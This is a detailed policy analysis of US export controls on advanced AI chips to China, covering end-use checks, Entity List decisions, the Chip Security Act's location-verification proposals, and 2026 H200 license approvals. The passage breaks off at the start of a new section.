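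Under a 2004 understanding between the US and Chinese governments, BIS must ask China's Ministry of Commerce for each visit, and the ministry arranges it and sends its own staff along. The customer therefore always has notice. If the customer is secretly part of a security service, another branch of the same government decides when the inspectors arrive.

When BIS can't confirm that a foreign company is genuine, for instance because it couldn't complete a check, it can put the company on the Unverified List. A listing doesn't mean that the company did anything wrong, and it restricts exports less than an Entity List entry does. Exporters can no longer use license exceptions for the company, and before shipping goods that need no license, they must get a signed statement from it about the end use and its willingness to accept a check.

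For about two years during the pandemic, the Chinese ministry allowed almost no checks. On 7 October 2022, the day BIS issued its chip controls, BIS's head of export enforcement, Matthew Axelrod, set deadlines. If a government prevented a check for 60 days after BIS requested it, BIS would start the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. After another 60 days without a check, BIS would start the process of moving the company to the Entity List. BIS also added 31 Chinese organizations to the Unverified List on 7 October.

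The threat at least led the ministry to begin allowing visits again within weeks. In December 2022, BIS took about two dozen Chinese organizations off the Unverified List after completing checks on them. It removed another 27 in August 2023. Russia continued to block visits, and BIS moved a group of Russian organizations to the Entity List.

A completed visit may not reveal who uses the servers. At the Chengdu company, inspectors would find two servers with the right serial numbers in the office of a firm that does analyze scans. They wouldn't see who logs in at night unless they examined the access records, which the company could edit. A pre-license check of the same office would reveal even less because the servers wouldn't be there yet.

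Visits are more useful when the number of chips is itself suspicious. Avellar and Grunewald point out that an inspector who knows only roughly how many chips a site should hold can still notice that the building is too small for them. This was roughly the suspicion about Megaspeed. According to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), a federal indictment now alleges that Megaspeed helped divert AI technology to China. The allegation goes further than the company's Entity List entry, which cited only a risk. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

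### Staff and money

Congress gave BIS about $191 million in fiscal 2025 and about $235 million in fiscal 2026. The bureau has had roughly 500 to 600 employees in recent years. They write rules and review licenses for every kind of dual-use item, and they also enforce the controls.

The Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal 2027, nearly double the 2026 figure. Avellar and Grunewald, who describe BIS as short of money and dependent on outdated technology, think even the full amount would not be enough. Congress sets the actual figure in an appropriations act. The defense authorization bill that lawmakers released in December 2026 would give the Commerce Department new duties over chips, but such bills don't normally provide the money to carry them out.

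More money would not lead to more inspection visits in China unless the Chinese ministry agreed to them. It would help more in Malaysia or Singapore, where governments have cooperated. For years, one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. BIS could also use the money to pay analysts to read Chinese procurement and company records, which it can do without anyone's permission.

Insiders are another source of information. Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025) describes a bill that would reward and protect people who report export violations to BIS. The Senate passed it in May 2026, and it then needed House approval. An engineer at the Chengdu company would know things about its night-time users that no inspector could see, but anyone in China who reported an intelligence service to the US government would take a grave risk. The bill is therefore more likely to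 produce tips about resellers and server builders outside China.

### The Super Micro indictment

In 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men tied to the server builder Super Micro, including an executive and another senior employee, with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. The alleged scheme included a staged inspection. According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary of the indictment, the real servers had already gone to China, and the defendants replaced them with non-working replicas that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection. A court has yet to decide whether these allegations are true.

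If prosecutors are right, the inspection failed because it relied on serial numbers on stickers, which don't prove that the labeled equipment is present. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that the company name its representatives in advance, and that inspectors check those people's credentials on arrival, look for tampered labels, and test whether the equipment runs. A stronger check uses the secret cryptographic key inside each advanced chip. The inspector sends a fresh random number to a chip that is switched on, and only a chip with the right key can produce the correct reply, so an empty case would fail whatever its label said.

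The case also bears on how much sellers' own checks are worth, because the red-flag system depends on the seller wanting to find out if a customer is lying. An executive who takes part in the scheme has access to the compliance file and knows which answers will pass the checks.

### Ten ways of verifying

Avellar and Grunewald compare ten methods that they believe BIS, exporters or outside auditors could put in place within about a year. They rate each method on how established it is, how reliably it would detect a violation, and how much access it needs.

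| Method | What it involves | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export document checks | Tracing a sample of chips through invoices and shipping papers | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspections | Visiting a data center and checking serial numbers | Established | High | Invasive |
| Remote video inspections | Watching a site through fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
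| Directed video walkthroughs | Instructing staff who carry a camera through the site | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return requests | Demanding that the owner hand in a particular chip at short notice | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Delay-based location checks | Timing a chip's replies to a server at a known place | Novel | High | Not invasive |
| Enhanced customer checks | Researching owners and hidden links before a sale | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
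| Audits of customer checks | Having an outsider confirm that the exporter did them | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Line-of-business checks | Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| Audits of rented computing | Adding up what a cloud company supplies to each customer | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive |

Avellar and Grunewald state that their ratings are judgments, and they ran no tests. They considered three kinds of opponent: well-resourced bodies linked to a state, companies that buy through shell companies, and brokers set up to sell to forbidden destinations. They rate a method "high" if it is hard for any of these opponents to evade, "medium" if a sophisticated opponent has a way around it, and "low" if a moderately resourced opponent can defeat it alone.

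Document checks rate low because people can forge papers and hide behind other companies. Line-of-business checks also rate low because a front company can have a business that justifies its order, as the Chengdu company does. A video inspection is cheaper than a visit but easier to fake, since software can now generate convincing live video of a server hall. An auditor can make faking harder by asking someone on site to do something unexpected, such as open a particular rack or hold up a code.

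Some of the high ratings look generous. On-site inspection gets a high rating, even though a few people allegedly used replicas to defeat the inspection described in the indictment. The rating makes sense for the improved inspection that Avellar and Grunewald recommend, but probably not for the ones BIS has carried out so far. They also describe several ways a sophisticated opponent could mislead a delay-based check, which sounds more like a medium rating by their definition.

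The most unusual proposal is random return requests, in which BIS would pick serial numbers at random from a chip registry and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. An owner whose chip had gone to China could hardly get it back in time. Avellar and Grunewald argue that the burden would be small, citing a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of faults. But the registry doesn't exist yet, and consulates would need secure storage and people who can recognize counterfeit chips.

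How well random sampling works depends on the share of chips that are missing. If a company's records list 1,000 chips but it has sold 100 of them to China, 22 random requests have about a 90 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. If it has sold only a single eight-chip server, the chance falls to 16 percent. Random sampling is therefore likely to catch a large smuggling operation but to miss the small purchases that a police bureau or a PLA laboratory would make.

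Audits of rented computing have the same bias. The auditor estimates the number of operations by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed in use and the running time. Eight H200s running for 30 days at 40 percent of their peak speed perform about 8 × 10²¹ operations, roughly one twelve-thousandth of the 10²⁶ that US regulators have used to identify the largest training runs. A customer can also divide its work among several cloud companies, so Avellar and Grunewald want the companies to share information, as banks do to combat fraud.

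The three methods rated high all verify where a chip is, while none of the four that examine the customer or the use is rated above medium. A regulator that adopted every method could be fairly sure that a server hadn't left Kuala Lumpur but would know little more than before about who was using it.

Avellar and Grunewald draw a related lesson from nuclear inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on the facilities that countries declared and missed Iraq's secret weapons program. It then began using a wider range of information about each country. Inspectors who visit a declared data center can likewise check only what the owner has declared. BIS needs procurement notices, customs records or a tip to find an undeclared one.

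### Outside auditors

Because BIS is so small, Avellar and Grunewald propose giving much of this work to private auditors accredited by BIS. No such system exists. Auditors would visit sites, trace documents and confirm that exporters had done their customer checks, while BIS staff would concentrate on the worrying cases. Auditors might need shipment data that is now confidential by law, and BIS would have to share it through a secure platform.

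Independent auditors would carry out far more checks than a dozen officers can manage, and might catch a seller that prefers not to look for problems. But if the exporter chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to please the exporter. Accreditation helps only if BIS checks some of the auditors' work and withdraws approval from those that miss obvious problems. Auditors also cannot compel a company to show its records, so BIS would have to make cooperation a condition of receiving chips.

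Auditors in China would be in danger. In March 2023, Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained five local employees. China widened its counter-espionage law the same year. A local auditor who reported that a medical imaging firm was working for the MSS would be giving a foreign government information about an intelligence service. Private auditors could therefore be useful in Malaysia but almost useless for identifying a Chinese security service in China.

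### How reply times bound a location

In a delay-based check, a trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends a random number to the chip. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the landmark measures the round-trip time. The signature shows which chip replied. Because no signal travels faster than light, the round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be.

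Light in an optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond (a thousandth of a second). Because the signal has to go there and back, each millisecond of delay allows a distance of at most 100 kilometers. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 400 kilometers away by fiber. It could be in a data center in Kuala Lumpur, a little over 300 kilometers away, but not in Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, which is almost 2,000 kilometers away. A reply from Hainan would take at least about 20 milliseconds over fiber.

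A slow reply proves much less. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 kilometers, so it could be in southern China or in Kuala Lumpur behind a slow network. An owner can always add delay to make the chip's location less certain. BIS would therefore have to treat the lack of a fast reply as a reason to investigate, and some honest data centers would be suspected.

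Making a distant chip look close is harder. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could shorten the delay with private high-speed lines. This works against a system that estimates distance from the usual speed of internet traffic, which takes detours and waits in queues. But no signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, so a reply after 4 milliseconds means the chip is at most 600 kilometers away. An attacker could get around this limit by taking over a landmark, or by extracting the chip's key and having another machine near the landmark answer for it.

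The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. Engineers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own version, which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. A chip can reply only once it is installed and connected to a network, so the method can't track a server while it is in a port or warehouse.

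A location check also does not reveal who is using the chip. When a police officer in Guangxi logs in to a server in Kuala Lumpur, the chip stays in Kuala Lumpur, and its reply to Singapore takes as long as it would if a local hospital were using it. The timing is also too coarse to distinguish between addresses in the same city. If an approved internet company in Shanghai moved an H200 to a state security office five kilometers away, the reply time would change by at most a twentieth of a millisecond, which ordinary network variation would hide. For chips that BIS has licensed for China, a location check can confirm only that they are in China.

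### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require checks of this kind. House members introduced it in May 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* (2025). It is now part of the annual defense bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote that week. As of 9 December, the act was not yet law.

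US exporters are expected to look into warning signs that a buyer is hiding who will use the chips or for what purpose. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can also send officials to check that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be and are being used as declared. In China, these visits require the cooperation of the Commerce Ministry. Under a policy announced in October 2022, if a foreign government prevents a check for 60 days, the bureau can begin the process of adding the company to its Unverified List, which restricts exports to it. If the government prevents the check for another 60 days, the bureau can begin the process of moving the company to the Entity List, which carries stricter licensing rules.

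The version of the Chip Security Act that the House committee approved would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that go abroad. The department could choose the mechanism, although people often describe it as a tracking device in every chip. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) had already listed the options as a delay-based check, a periodic audit of the site, or a periodic certification by an American company that it still controls all its chips. A certification would add little protection against a seller that was itself involved in smuggling.

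Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a company with something to hide could prepare for them. This is a fair reading, although the word doesn't prevent the department from requiring surprise visits. Rehman also considers the deadlines too long, but they are upper limits, and the department could act sooner if it had the staff.

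The industry disputes whether the mechanisms are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. In November, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported that, according to Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the act, Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could track its chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment. The working H100 version supports Foster's view that a check is feasible, but nobody has yet shown how well one works against an owner determined to defeat it.

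The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the act, also argues on economic grounds that without location checks, BIS has to choose between broad restrictions that drive customers to Chinese chips and generous exports that smugglers can exploit. This argument is persuasive for sales to countries such as Malaysia, where the main worry is that chips will leave the country, but much weaker for licensed sales to China, where the worry is who uses them. The act would also do nothing about the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have probably already brought into China, unless their owners chose to install the new software.

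The defense bill may cover some of the users that location checks miss. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would require the Commerce Department to start licensing remote access to such chips. A cloud company in Kuala Lumpur would then have to run its own check on whoever rents a server. It would use the same lists and have the same difficulty recognizing a well-disguised front company.

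## How findings enter listing and licensing decisions

When a sale needs a license, the seller has to tell BIS who the customer is, and officials can check this against intelligence the seller doesn't have. The front company in Chengdu passed its seller's checks, so if it tries to buy two servers with H200s, the license review is the last chance before shipment to connect it with the state security department behind it.

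### From filing to decision

The seller files its application online. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the part of the EAR on license review, then gives BIS nine days to return the application, approve it, announce that it intends to deny it, or refer it to other departments. BIS must consider the item, its end use and the reliability of every party, and "review any available intelligence information". The regulation does not mention procurement notices or company registries. Officials may use them but do not have to search Chinese tenders for a firm's name.

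BIS also writes Bona Fides Information Reports on some foreign parties, which assess the risk of letting them take part in an export. If a director of the Chengdu company had won a prize from the MSS, such a report would be a natural place to record it.

The Departments of Defense, State and Energy can review any application, although they may tell BIS that they don't need to see certain types. Defense focuses on items controlled for national security and regional stability. State also covers crime control, so it is the department most likely to raise police abuses, and Energy deals mainly with nuclear risks. Each department has 30 days from the referral to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite the law and regulation that support them. If a department misses the deadline, BIS may assume that it has no objection.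 A reviewer with only a vague suspicion about the Chengdu company therefore has 30 days to find reasons and a legal basis for recommending denial.

Reviewers outside BIS may not see all the evidence the government holds on a customer. *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that BIS kept its reports on foreign parties on a classified website that few people in other departments could open. Energy officials said they did not always know that a report existed. Some reviewers had recommended denial just to start a formal dispute, because BIS shares more information at that stage. Commerce agreed with GAO that it should improve access.

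If the departments disagree about an application, it goes to the Operating Committee, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Operating Committee (OC)* page describes as the first step in resolving a dispute. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the committee's chair, who hears from the departments, and from the applicant if it wishes to appear, and then decides alone. A department that loses has five days to appeal, and can also appeal at each later stage.

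| Stage | Who decides | Latest day |
|---|---|---|
| First review | BIS | 9 |
| Recommendations | Defense, State and Energy advise BIS | 39 |
| Operating Committee | The chair | 53 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 69 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote | 85 |
| Appeal to the President | The President | Appeal due by day 90 |

No department can veto a license. The Pentagon could object to the Chengdu sale and lose at every stage. If Defense, State and Energy all objected, however, they could outvote Commerce on either of the two higher bodies. They would have to appeal first, and they might not do so over two servers, because a Senate-confirmed official must sign the first appeal and the head of the department must make the later ones.

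Reviews can also take longer than the 90-day limit, which excludes time the applicant spends answering questions or negotiating conditions, and usually time officials spend on a pre-license check. If China's government prevents a check, reviewers must consider this, but the application does not automatically fail. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*, BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, in an average of 62 days. It completed 54 pre-license checks in fiscal 2025, or about one for every 565 applications, so reviewers judge nearly all customers from documents.

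### Conditions and denials

If reviewers are uneasy about a customer but can't justify a denial, they can ask for conditions. They might approve the Chengdu sale only if the company keeps access records and lets inspectors read them. An approval is valid only for the items, uses and parties described in the application.

Defense officials told GAO that BIS had removed conditions from seven licenses after the Operating Committee had agreed to those conditions. BIS acknowledged doing so for five, explaining that some conditions repeated promises the exporter had made and others did not apply to the transaction. That may well be true, but the Defense officials learned of the removals only by chance, when they looked up old licenses as precedents. BIS said it had agreed in 2023 to send such disagreements to the dispute process instead, but the seven licenses had already been through that process.

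BIS returns an application without a decision if the sale needs no license or the paperwork has serious gaps. If it intends to deny a license, it tells the applicant, who has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS changes its mind, the denial becomes final 45 days after the notice, and the applicant then has 45 days to appeal. BIS explains its reasons only as far as national security allows, so the Chengdu company's seller might never learn that its customer was a front, and the next seller the company approached would know even less.

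If BIS approves the sale and later discovers that the application concealed a material fact, the license is void from the day it was issued. This could help prosecutors, but it would not recover the servers.

### Adding a name to the Entity List

The government uses the Entity List to warn every seller about a buyer, whereas a license decision concerns only one sale. The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the list. The Commerce Department chairs the committee, and the other members are the Departments of Defense, State, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Any member can propose a name, and the committee is supposed to vote within 30 days after the chair circulates the proposal.

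The committee adds an organization by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one or change its entry, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025). A single department can therefore block a removal or change. A listed organization may petition for removal, and the bureau estimates that preparing the request takes 15 hours.

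To list an entity, the committee needs reasonable cause based on specific facts, which is a lower standard than an intelligence report must meet to say "almost certainly". Outside researchers don't sit on the committee, but a member department can base a proposal on their published work. The published reason for a listing is usually a sentence or two with no sources, so outsiders can rarely tell whether the committee relied on a procurement notice, an informant or an intercepted message.

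Megaspeed's listing in November 2026 suggests that a majority is not always enough. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had for months favored listing the company but that Commerce "has the pen", according to the Associated Press' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026). The trade representative has no seat on the committee, but the other three departments would be a majority even if all five members voted.

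*Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) gives a fuller account, based on six unnamed people who heard the discussions or were briefed on them. It reports that President Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, in August and on 5 November, but that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick held it up each time. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the other allegations. BIS filed the listing on 23 November. By then, Jensen Huang had briefly lost his job as Nvidia's chief executive over a scandal involving Megaspeed. Neither account establishes whether the committee had voted earlier, so the delay may have come before or after a vote.

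Bot Mutiny reports that the seven companies now need a license for every item subject to the EAR, and that BIS presumes denial. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) identifies one of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, as a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. If that is correct, BIS has listed a subsidiary of a company it has approved to buy H200s. A subsidiary's listing does not extend to its parent.

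How much a listing restricts a company depends on how readily BIS grants licenses afterwards. By the bureau's count, the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licenses (about 44 a month) for sales to listed companies, most of them for Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. From April to December 2025, BIS granted 16, which it says were only for unusual situations, such as closing operations in sanctioned countries. Congress now requires BIS to report every year on license applications involving listed organizations, according to Mondaq's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*.

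### Letters to individual companies

BIS can act more quickly, without a vote of the End-User Review Committee, by telling one company that it needs a license for a particular product, customer or country. Lawyers call this notice an "is informed" letter, because the EAR require a license once BIS has informed the company. An official can give the notice by phone and confirm it in writing within two working days.

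Nvidia learned of two of the most important chip controls through direct notices. In August 2022, about six weeks before BIS published its China-wide rule, the US government informed the company by letter that it needed a license to send the A100 and H100 there. The April 2025 license requirement for the H20 also began as a notice to Nvidia.

Letters are useful when officials suspect a customer but aren't ready to accuse it in public. Under the military end-user rule, BIS can require a license if it sees an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military end-user, a term that includes civilian intelligence services. It does not have to show that the customer is itself a military end-user. A letter would add little to the Chengdu company's H200 order, which needs a license anyway. But if the company ordered below-threshold graphics cards, a letter could stop a sale that would otherwise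 need no license.

However, a letter binds only the company that receives it. The Chengdu company could order the same cards from a second seller that BIS had not contacted. Letters are also normally private, so nobody outside the government can count how many concern Chinese police or intelligence customers. The public learned of Nvidia's letter because the company had to warn its investors.

### Sitonholy

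Sitonholy, a reseller in Tianjin, is one of the few companies with both a public record of a sale to a military cyber unit and a later US listing. The Wire China reports that in 2022 the company won a 780,000 yuan (about $117,000) contract to supply "high-speed data processing accelerators" to a unit in Guangdong that is now part of the Cyberspace Force. Sitonholy was then an "elite" partner of Nvidia, a title for resellers with proven experience of Nvidia's technology.

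BIS put Sitonholy and three other Chinese companies on the Entity List in April 2024 for acquiring or trying to acquire American items in support of China's military modernization. An export enforcement official told a Senate subcommittee at the time that the four had been involved in supplying AI chips for military programs. The listing came at least fifteen months after the award, and until then a seller who checked the Entity List would not have found Sitonholy on it.

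The contract fits the reason BIS gave for the listing, but no public evidence shows that it led to the listing. BIS did not name the Guangdong unit or cite any tender. WireScreen published its analysis of the procurement records in 2026, two years after the listing, so the analysis cannot have prompted it. Officials might have found the award notice themselves, or relied on shipping records, informants or a different contract.

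The notice also does not specify what Sitonholy delivered, if anything. "Accelerators" could mean Nvidia's A100s or something weaker, and the company may have bought them before the chip controls took effect. BIS listed Sitonholy for a pattern of acquiring or trying to acquire goods, so the listing does not depend on whether this unit received its hardware.

Sitonholy still displays its Nvidia title on its website, but Nvidia told The Wire China that it hasn't done business with the company for several years. An analyst who relied on the website would therefore get the relationship wrong. Before April 2024, anyone checking only the Entity List would also have missed Sitonholy's military customer.

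### What an H200 applicant has to show

The H200 is the current test of whether the Bureau of Industry and Security can separate acceptable Chinese customers from unacceptable ones. The bureau's January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and a total memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both limits, with a score of about 15,800 and a memory speed of about 4,800 gigabytes per second.

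Several of the conditions apply regardless of who the customer is. The exporter must show that sales to China won't delay American orders. For each product, the total processing power it ships to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than stated in the application.

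Besides the three confirmations about military users, listed parties and remote access, the exporter must obtain a description of how the customer will screen its own users, describe the site's physical security, and give BIS a list of intended remote users from China and seven other countries. If the customer rents out computing, the exporter must also verify that the customer won't pass models trained on the chips to users that BIS doesn't know about. Listing remote users may be manageable for a carmaker, but Alibaba and Tencent run two of China's largest cloud businesses, and any list of their intended users would soon be out of date.

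The rule requires an independent laboratory to test the chips but doesn't require anyone independent to examine the customer. An exporter can therefore meet the identity conditions largely with information from the customer. BIS promises to confirm the accuracy of the relevant statements "using any methods it deems appropriate", but the Chinese government can keep BIS inspectors out of a Chinese data center.

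The easier review policy also covers only exports from the United States to end-users in China and Macau. If Tencent wanted H200s for a data center in Malaysia, BIS would presume denial, even though American officials could inspect that site more easily than one in Shenzhen. The restriction makes sense as a way to close a smuggling route, but it sends the approved chips to the country where checking their users is hardest.

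### H200 approvals and shipments

License records are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish those for Nvidia's and AMD's AI chips. The committee announced the release in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

The records cover 21 applications to sell the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 of the more than 3.4 million chips requested, about a quarter, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The approved chips included 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for the search company Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

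All four of those buyers are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31 percent of the approved chips. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) adds that the Pentagon put some approved companies on the list only after BIS had cleared their licenses. Congress defined a Chinese military company more broadly than the EAR define a military end-user, so the approvals don't necessarily contradict the list. But the Pentagon takes part in license reviews, so its reviewers could have raised any evidence it was gathering for the list. The published figures don't include the reviewers' recommendations.

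Far fewer chips shipped than were approved. The records that Mast released are labeled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July of "minimal exports". ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips by August, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), and Nvidia stopped shipping in November.

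Chinese import restrictions caused much of the gap. China was issuing import licenses case by case and required most of each company's allowance to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). The small volume of shipments is therefore poor evidence that the American customer checks blocked any buyers.

Accounts differ on how carefully BIS reviewed the applications. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals, citing three people with knowledge of the matter. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that two of them said Kessler had sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections. Nvidia told the Associated Press that the process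 had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions. Both accounts could be true, since a slow review can still end in a hurried decision. The dispute process allows Commerce to decide against another department, but that department can appeal. It is not known whether any department did.

### The universities that sought H200s

In June 2026, Bloomberg found that at least seven universities that support China's armed forces had sought the H200. The January rule was meant to exclude such buyers. An applicant cannot make the required confirmation for a university on the Entity List. For any other university, the applicant must judge whether its work makes it a military end-user, which would be hard to deny if it has a public record of weapons research.

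Bloomberg's finding concerns requests, and the known licensed buyers are large technology companies, so the finding does not show that the license reviews failed. Licensed exports were still minimal in July, so any H200s the universities had obtained by June probably came from smugglers or unauthorized resellers.

The finding shows how licensed sales could make enforcement harder. The sixteen H100s that a PLA laboratory requested in 2025 equal about 0.02 percent of Alibaba's H200 allowance. If an approved company resold sixteen H200s, or let a university log in to them, its total order would look the same. To detect this, BIS would need to examine the company's user records or notice the university's tender.

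### Listings in diplomacy

Whether an organization stays on the list can depend on diplomacy as well as on the evidence against it. On 16 November 2023, BIS removed the MPS's Institute of Forensic Science, one day after President Biden and Xi Jinping met in California and agreed to resume cooperation against drugs. Beijing had complained that the listing hindered this cooperation. US officials openly linked the removal to China's willingness to act against the trade in chemicals for making fentanyl, an opioid that was killing tens of thousands of Americans a year. They did not argue that BIS had been wrong about the institute's role in abuses in Xinjiang.

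The removal changed little for AI chips. The institute belongs directly to the ministry, so even a narrow reading of "national police" should cover it. A seller would still need a license to send it controlled chips or the weaker chips on the military rule's item list. The institute mainly regained access to ordinary American goods.

Washington has also given up license requirements it had imposed by letter as part of trade talks with China. In May 2025, BIS told the main suppliers of chip-design software that they needed licenses to sell to China. It withdrew the requirement in early July, after the two governments reached a trade understanding.

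The truce of November 2025 led to the suspension of the affiliates rule, among other effects. That December, the Financial Times reported that Washington had halted plans to sanction the MSS over a hacking campaign and would hold back major new export controls to protect the truce. Those sanctions would have been separate from the Entity List, but the MSS is one of the services that the end-user rules are meant to restrict.

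New Chinese listings appear to have slowed sharply. In September 2025, Kharon, a sanctions-risk research company, counted 23 Chinese companies among 32 additions BIS made during trade talks. BIS seems to have made no comparable round of Chinese additions since the truce, and the seven companies in the Megaspeed case are all in Southeast Asia. The truce is unlikely to be the only reason for the slowdown. Worldwide additions had already fallen from 465 in fiscal 2023, when BIS was listing many suppliers to Russia, to 142 in 2025.

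### Should listings be bargaining terms?

Supporters of bargaining can point out that a listing is only one way to protect American interests. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, so a new round of listings could hurt the United States more than the listed companies. Lutnick made a similar argument when he warned colleagues that new controls "will start a trade war with China", according to Caputo and Curi. The analyst Holger Mueller told SiliconANGLE (2025) that the decision to allow H200 sales was really a trade of chips for rare earths that benefited both sides. The forensic institute supports their case better, because the United States gave up little control over AI hardware and got help with a drug that was killing Americans.

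Bargaining can also help BIS enforce the controls. In 2022, for example, BIS got inspectors back into China by threatening to list companies they could not visit.

Critics object to removing organizations from the list in exchange for unrelated concessions. Webull's *Nvidia Starts H200 AI Chip Shipments to China* reported that Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused the administration of using export controls as "a bargaining chip in broader negotiations with China". If a police body can leave the list because of a deal on drugs, a seller can't tell from its removal whether the body has changed. Such deals also give Beijing a reason to withhold cooperation on other subjects until Washington offers another removal.

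The objection is even stronger when the government delays a new listing. Removals are public, so Congress and the press can ask what the United States received in return, but outsiders usually can't see a decision not to list a company. Sellers also bear some of the risk, because they rely on the Entity List to learn what the government knows about a buyer. While officials hold a listing until a trade negotiation ends, an honest seller can screen a suspected supplier to the PLA, find no match and ship it below-threshold chips without asking BIS.

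## Targeting named users or restricting the whole country

Even if BIS listed every suspect buyer as soon as it had the evidence, China's security services would still buy from the same market as civilian customers. WireScreen found that several of Tsinghua University's chip suppliers also deal with military organizations, defense-affiliated universities or companies on the Entity List. Such a supplier can order a chip for a civilian customer and then sell it to a military one without the chip crossing a border. American policymakers disagree about whether identifying users can work in this market.

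### Three positions

Supporters of targeted control would sell to ordinary Chinese companies and refuse the security services. The January 2026 rule on H200s comes closest to this approach. The main attraction of targeting is that it spares civilian trade, whereas a ban cuts off every carmaker and games company because of what a small minority of buyers do. According to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026), Jensen Huang has also argued that continued sales would preserve American technological leadership and keep Chinese customers reliant on American technology.

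Under country-wide control, BIS would refuse the chips to all Chinese buyers, so a front company would gain nothing by hiding its owner. McFaul and Bresnick argue that greater access to American computing would probably strengthen China's military AI, although they don't endorse a particular bill. Benson and Goldstein (2026) argue in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* that "[c]ompute granted in one part of the ecosystem frees up capacity elsewhere," which would hold even if every customer check worked. If Tencent gets H200s, for instance, it needs fewer of the chips already in China, and a police contractor can rent those.

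John Moolenaar goes further in The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*, claiming that sales to "ostensibly non military end users" will "inevitably" lead to violations. His claim is too strong for any single sale but plausible for the program as a whole. If buyers diverted one in a thousand of the roughly 880,000 chips that BIS approved, the security services could fill 110 eight-chip servers.

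Nvidia argues that neither policy makes much difference to the Chinese military, because it can use Chinese chips.

### Nvidia and CSET on what the PLA needs

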